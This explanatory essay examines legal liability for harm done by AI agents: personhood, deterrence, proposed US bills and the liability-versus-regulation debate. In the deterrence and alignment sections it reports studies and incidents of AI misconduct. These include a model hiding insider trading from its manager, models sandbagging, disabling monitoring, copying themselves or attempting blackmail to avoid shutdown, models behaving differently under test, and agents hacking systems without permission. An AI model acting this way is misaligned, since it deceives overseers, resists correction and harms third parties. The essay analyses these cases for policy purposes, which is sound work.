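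The evidence that trade reduces violence is about humans. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. But people want many things besides winning, including safety for their families, and nobody knows whether a misaligned system's goals would allow as much compromise.

### Which AI system would pay?

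To punish the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a court would have to tell them apart from those that refused to take part. That could be hard, because many may have been copies of the same model and none had a body or a bank account. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that penalizing the wrong system deters nobody.

One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Only systems with its digital certificate could act for it, so an investigator could trace each certified action to the corporation and its owners. The systems running it would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might spend the corporation's money on different ones. Over time, the corporation should start to behave like a single agent that a fine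 could influence.

This answer is ingenious, but it depends on the systems doing their important business through the corporation. An agent planning a break-in would have good reason not to use its certificate. The proposal would work better if banks and cloud providers refused to deal with uncertified agents.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also treats personhood as a practical tool. Society could choose which rights and responsibilities to combine. For example, it could create an "individual" that can be sanctioned when an AI system makes contracts.

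### The case against AI persons

Legal systems have long given legal personality to things that are not human. In India, for example, a Hindu idol can own property. In a 2026 paper described in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that these legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position.

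Rajagopalan finds that existing liability rules fail most clearly when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. Personhood would not solve this problem, because the victim could sue the agent but would have no representative to question, no assets to collect and no way to make the agent stop. She would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, which include registration, proof of ability to pay and the power to suspend operations. People with something to hide may not register their agents, but cloud providers could turn away unregistered agents, as airports can with unregistered planes.

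The algorithmic corporation partly meets this objection, since it has human owners and can hold assets. But companies might use AI persons as shields against liability. A developer could put $1 million into an AI person, have it do work that might cause $100 million of harm, and leave the victims to share the $1 million. Arbel and colleagues would hold the owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Victims would do better than under negligence, where a careful owner now owes them nothing, but they could do much worse than under strict liability.

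Personhood could also partly undo California's section 1714.46, because defendants might then be able to assign some of the fault to the AI system. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors put 65% of the fault on an AI system. If a real jury did the same, the AI system had no money, and each party owed only its own share, the victim of a $100,000 loss would be left $65,000 short. A legislature that made AI systems legal persons would therefore need to keep their makers jointly liable, or at least require enough insurance to cover the AI system's share.

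The European Parliament faced a similar objection in 2017, when it suggested considering "electronic persons" that would pay for damage done by the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea, and one of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, said manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility. In 2020 the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality.

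### Two kinds of legal person

Alexander and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of personhood that people often confuse in these debates. One is the fictional personhood of a company, which the law creates and can abolish. The other is the legal identity of a human being, which the law recognises because of facts about human nature, such as dignity, and which brings basic rights, including life, due process and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues argue that treating every AI system as an object may eventually make the law incoherent, for example if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them money.

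The algorithmic corporation is a person only as a legal fiction, and Salib and Goldstein likewise base their case on human safety, not on what AI systems deserve. A court can punish a company by fining or dissolving it, but a system with a right to life could object to deletion, and one with a right to freedom from slavery could hardly remain a developer's property. Fictional personhood avoids these problems. However, a legislature could take it away, so a misaligned system would have less reason to rely on it.

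Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law forbid it, along with personhood for animals and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

These bans conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, but probably not with law-following AI, because giving an AI legal duties need not make it a legal person. The algorithmic corporation is harder to classify, since the legal person would be the corporation, not the software running it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that people can already set up an American limited liability company controlled by software, and a ban on AI personhood might not prevent this.

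### Would an AI system fear a penalty?

Taking an AI system's property can compensate a victim whatever the system wants, but it can deter the system only if losing the property would hinder its goals. Unlike a company's managers and shareholders, an AI agent might care only about finishing its current task, in which case a judgment two years later would not deter it. Deterrence therefore depends much more on the target's aims for AI systems than for companies.

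Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents already adjust when an option has drawbacks. For instance, an agent may move a job to the cloud if old hardware would slow it down. This shows that agents can adapt to immediate obstacles, but a lawsuit is distant and uncertain, and a capable agent may find it easier to avoid detection than to obey the law.

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research tested something closer to a legal threat in 2023. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure and gave it a merger tip that it could not legally trade on. It usually traded on the tip anyway and then hid the reason from its manager. It did this less often when the researchers described a higher risk of getting caught, but it sometimes traded on the tip even when that risk was very high. This suggests that a stated risk can influence a model. But GPT-4 had no money of its own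 to lose, and it may have been imitating how a human trader would behave.

Developers also directly instruct their models to obey the law. OpenAI's published rules for its models include following applicable laws, though *Law-Following AI* notes that it is unclear how well the models comply.

Salib and Goldstein describe experiments in which models that expected to be replaced made deliberate mistakes or tried to disable monitoring or copy themselves elsewhere. In simulations that Arbel and colleagues cite, models attempted blackmail to prevent a shutdown. A system that cared enough about its property or survival to fear a court might likewise hide its assets, alter its logs or threaten a witness. Many safety researchers instead want an agent that does not mind being switched off. Such an agent would be safer, but the threat of deletion would not deter it.

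## Which laws have been proposed, and does liability need regulation beside it?

American legislators have mostly focused on the companies behind AI systems rather than on punishing the systems themselves. Some bills try to close gaps that the recent lawsuits have exposed, such as the need to prove that a human knew about a break-in, while others would make developers harder to sue.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers relying on lawsuits to writing new safety rules. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced that leading AI executives had signed a voluntary commitment to safety testing, which President Trump called "morally binding". Victims cannot sue over a moral obligation, so this policy works only if liability law is effective.

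### Hacking by AI agents

The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face attack, the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But the agents were not employees, and the federal hacking statute requires that a human intended to gain access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

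Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Roll Call reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties for hacking. The standard for developers may be lower than recklessness. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) says a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

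A developer that merely should have known is careless, not reckless. Carelessness is an ordinary basis for damages but a harsh one for prison, which Murphy has said executives could face. In a case like the July attack, the two standards might lead to the same result. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it knew they might be able to. The dispute would be about safeguards, and OpenAI has already published evidence that better ones were available. But prosecutors could not charge OpenAI with a new offence over the July attack, because the Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime at the time.

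Bailey is unsure whether amending the statute would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply to any technology. Congress could address that concern by covering all software that chooses its own targets, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

The senators had probably not introduced the bill by 1 October 2026, and it still seems to have no bill number. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. But a day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it, and Hawley's own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers only to an announcement.

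LaCasse reports that one of Ohm's own two proposals is for Congress to let people sue developers and deployers under the same statute for damage and losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Victims already have a right to sue, so this would add little unless Congress also dropped the requirement of intentional access and the bar on claims for negligent software design.

Ohm also recommended strict liability when a cyberattack involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. That would help the family of a patient who died because agents shut down a hospital's emergency department. It would not help Hugging Face, which suffered no physical injury, or the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot, because there was no cyberattack.

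### Making AI a product

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle nationwide whether an AI system is a product. Developers would be liable for carelessness in designing a system or failing to warn about it, and for broken promises about what it does. They would also be strictly liable for selling or distributing a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if they had "exercised all possible care". A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

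The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it had never designed its agent to cheat. However, a claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable safer design existed, as many states already require. If no known training method removes a dangerous tendency, the claimant would instead have to show that the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

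The bill would do little for Hugging Face. It lets individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, which seems to leave out companies, even though one of its headings mentions harm to businesses. It also requires that the defect exist when the developer sells or distributes the system, and one of the models in the July attack was an internal prototype.

Families suing over chatbots would benefit more from the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

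Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties need this most, because they have no chance to negotiate a contract with the developer. How much the act would help them depends on whether they would still have to prove carelessness.

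| Proposal | Who would be liable | Basis of liability | Who could sue or prosecute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Reckless design or deployment, or perhaps a developer's careless design | US and state attorneys general, and probably victims | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Negligence, broken promises or a dangerous defect | Individuals, US and state attorneys general | Introduced on 29 September 2025, in committee |
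| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Third parties | Draft of 7 October 2026 |
| Ohm's proposals | Developers and deployers | Cyberattacks by agents, with strict liability for death or serious injury | Victims | Testimony of 30 September 2026 |

States could also act without Congress. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill on product liability, in addition to its bill on catastrophic harm. Under the model bill, victims could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. Defendants could not argue that a model "acted on its own", a defence California already bars.

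### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for developers of AI systems that licensed professionals use, such as a diagnostic tool for doctors. According to PYMNTS, developers would qualify only if they published key design specifications and a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. A doctor who has this information can judge when to trust the tool, and can be sued for trusting it too much. That is reasonable for faults the developer knows about and discloses, but a developer cannot disclose a tendency it has not discovered. If such a tendency harmed a patient, the doctor might not have been careless, and the patient would then have nobody to sue.

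Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies could earn through outside audits and disclosure. A company that nobody can sue has less reason to avoid testing or hide the results, but also less reason to fix the problems it finds.

In the earlier example, human oversight reduces the agent's expected harm from $10 million to $4 million a year. Suppose the law requires this oversight and gives immunity to any company that provides it. A new monitoring tool then becomes available that costs $1 million a year and would reduce the harm by another $2 million. An immune company has no financial reason to buy the tool, although society would gain $1 million a year. Under strict liability, the company would buy it to avoid paying $2 million in damages. Under negligence, it would probably buy it too, but only if it expected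 a court to find it at fault for not using the tool.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary even of conditional immunity because companies would do no more than the conditions required, and safety practices could stop developing while researchers still know little about how to make AI safe.

Some proposals would protect developers while requiring little of them. One federal policy framework, summarised by The Fulcrum, would not hold AI developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If Congress made this a complete defence, developers would have even more reason to claim that an agent's crimes were the user's idea, and developers often hold the records that could prove otherwise.

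### When federal law overrides state law

Victims now rely almost entirely on state law, so a federal act that replaced it could matter more than any safe harbour. In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill but had not published its text. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would override state AI laws and give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

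Much depends on what counts as a state AI law. If the term covers only statutes written for AI, California could lose section 1714.46, but Hugging Face could still sue for negligence. A broader definition might bar such suits too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during a heart procedure. A federal statute overrode any additional state "requirement" for devices of that kind, which regulators had examined and approved. The US Supreme Court held that the ordinary duties of tort law were such requirements, so the patient's claims failed.

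Congress can include a clause in a federal statute that preserves ordinary lawsuits, but courts may still bar some of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued the manufacturer. The federal safety statute had such a clause, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim, five to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. If a regulator let AI developers choose among several ways of monitoring their agents, a victim might likewise be unable to argue that a developer should have chosen a better one.

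Other drafts differ in how much state law they would override. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This would threaten AI-specific statutes more than general negligence law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm and would override some state rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would let states keep stronger protections. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict.

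### Van der Merwe and colleagues against Weil

The negotiators' bill would combine a duty of care with direct government control. Contributors to the legal website Lawfare debated in 2024 whether AI needs both. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until there is proper regulation, and then play a supporting role. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Gabriel Weil replied that liability should be central.

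*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, sets out general reasons for choosing between the two. Liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and it can cost less to run because courts only deal with accidents that happen. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims would often fail to sue.

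Frontier AI has all of these features, which is partly why the two sides disagree. Van der Merwe and colleagues emphasise harms that companies could not pay for and harms that victims could not trace, since someone whose bank login is stolen, for example, may never learn that AI was involved. They also point out that lawsuits can take years and that most end in settlements, which create no new law.

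Their most interesting objection is that liability lets the most optimistic developer release a harmful system, even if developers estimate harm correctly on average. Suppose five developers could each release a system that is worth $5 million to its owner but would do $6 million of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $4 million, $5.5 million, $6 million, $6.5 million and $8 million. The average is right, but the developer with the lowest estimate will release its system, expecting to make $1 million after paying damages. A regulator could require the same precautions from all five, whatever their estimates.

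Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability is the more direct tool, because the basic problem is that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost. A regulator would also have to estimate the cost of each rule, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. He accepts that rules are good at getting companies to adopt established safety practices, but doubts they would encourage companies to find better ones, which he expects strict liability to do.

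Weil proposes legislation that sets liability rules in advance, because courts are slow, and compulsory insurance, because developers are optimistic. He rejects the American nuclear scheme as a model because it limits what operators pay. That limit might be acceptable for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but he thinks only a ban on models above a certain level of capability could ensure safety for AI.

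Weil is probably right that no regulator could write a rule today that guarantees an aligned model, but more modest rules would be useful. A law could require a developer to suspend testing whenever agents reach the internet without permission, and to find out why before resuming. OpenAI noticed this happening in late May 2026, so such a rule might have prevented the July attack. Weil could answer that a company facing strict liability would have stopped anyway. But a company only fears damages if it expects somebody to claim them, and Hugging Face has apparently not sued. A regulator could have fined OpenAI without waiting for a lawsuit.

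Weil accepts that tort law has limits. It cannot deal with election interference, or with a company that releases a model freely and so helps its competitors catch up and take more risks. It may fail if governments take over AI development, or if developers move to countries with weaker laws. Companies may also be unable to protect their models from other governments' hackers, however much they stand to lose. His scheme adds insurance, subsidies for safety research and perhaps direct rules on freely released models, so it includes a good deal of regulation. The two sides now seem to disagree mainly about whether to rely more on liability or on regulation.

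### The free-market case

Free-market writers are divided about liability. Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should generally let people try new technologies and leave courts to deal with any harm afterwards. On this view, tort law is attractive because it replaces regulation. This view is close to the White House's position, but it would be hard to combine with immunity for developers. Without safety rules or lawsuits, only customers and competitors would be left to discipline a company, and neither is likely to care much about harm to outsiders, such as a stranger whose server gets hacked.

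Dean Ball is more worried about tort law itself, so he would like contracts to divide most of the risk. Even so, his draft federal statute would preserve the states' authority over common law, including negligence suits, as well as over consumer protection and contracts. In the draft's findings, he objects to the growing variety of state rules on how developers design, train and release models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way for developers to avoid some of those suits. Private bodies, supervised by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from liability for customers' misuse. Specialists could update the standards faster than Congress could, but developers would prefer a lenient certifier, so the government would need to supervise the certifiers closely.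 The protection should not cover harm that an agent causes by itself, because a certificate is least reliable for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

The other common objection is that any new burden would help China. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete. This is a serious argument against rules that delay every release by months. It is a weaker argument against making a company pay when its agents break into someone else's computers, since the likely victims include American companies and government agencies.

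### How safety rules and lawsuits work together

Safety rules make negligence much easier to prove. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy without lights after dark died in a collision with a car. New York's highest court held that breaking the lighting law without an excuse was negligent in itself, so jurors could not decide that it was reasonable. If a statute required developers to keep logs that their AI agents could not alter, someone harmed by an agent would not need experts to show that a careful developer keeps such logs. The victim would still have to show that the failure to keep them caused the harm.

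Damages also strengthen the rules. A developer that expects regulators to overlook a violation may still worry that a claimant's lawyers will find it. Juries can also hold a developer liable even if it complied with outdated rules, because American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, not a complete defence. Under the AI LEAD Act, likewise, a system that followed every safety rule could still be found defective, and one that broke a rule would count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce.

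Developers will say it is unfair to make them obey a regulator and then hold them liable for doing so. This argument is strongest when the regulator has examined a particular product in detail, as with the catheter in *Riegel*, and weak when the company has only published some documents about its model.

Regulation can also produce evidence that victims could not get on their own. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. At the September hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked Congress to make developers disclose incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted qualified outsiders to test models throughout development, with the same access as employees. If outsiders test the models anyway, a company cannot protect itself in court by choosing not to look for problems.

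Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest other ways to remove that incentive. A legislature could require companies to investigate and document risks, or let them use the investigation as evidence that they were careful. It could also impose strict liability for certain risks. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a duty to test models for unexpected abilities and monitor them after release, and a rule that makes a person or company liable when a model acts without human oversight.

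### Who has to understand alignment?

Regulators would need to understand alignment most if they had the power to block unsafe models, because they would have to judge each model before its release. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a regulator could approve a misaligned model by mistake, and the developer would then cite the approval in court. Rules about logs, security and incident reports require much less understanding of alignment, because an inspector can check whether a log exists without knowing why the agent acted as it did.

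Under negligence, a court needs some of the same knowledge, but only after the accident and about one system. The court would rely on expert witnesses, but Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many leading experts have close professional and social ties to the companies, which could make independent testimony hard to find.

Strict liability depends least on what regulators and courts know about alignment, but it still relies on developers to judge their own systems correctly. Outside testing would therefore be worth requiring even under strict liability.
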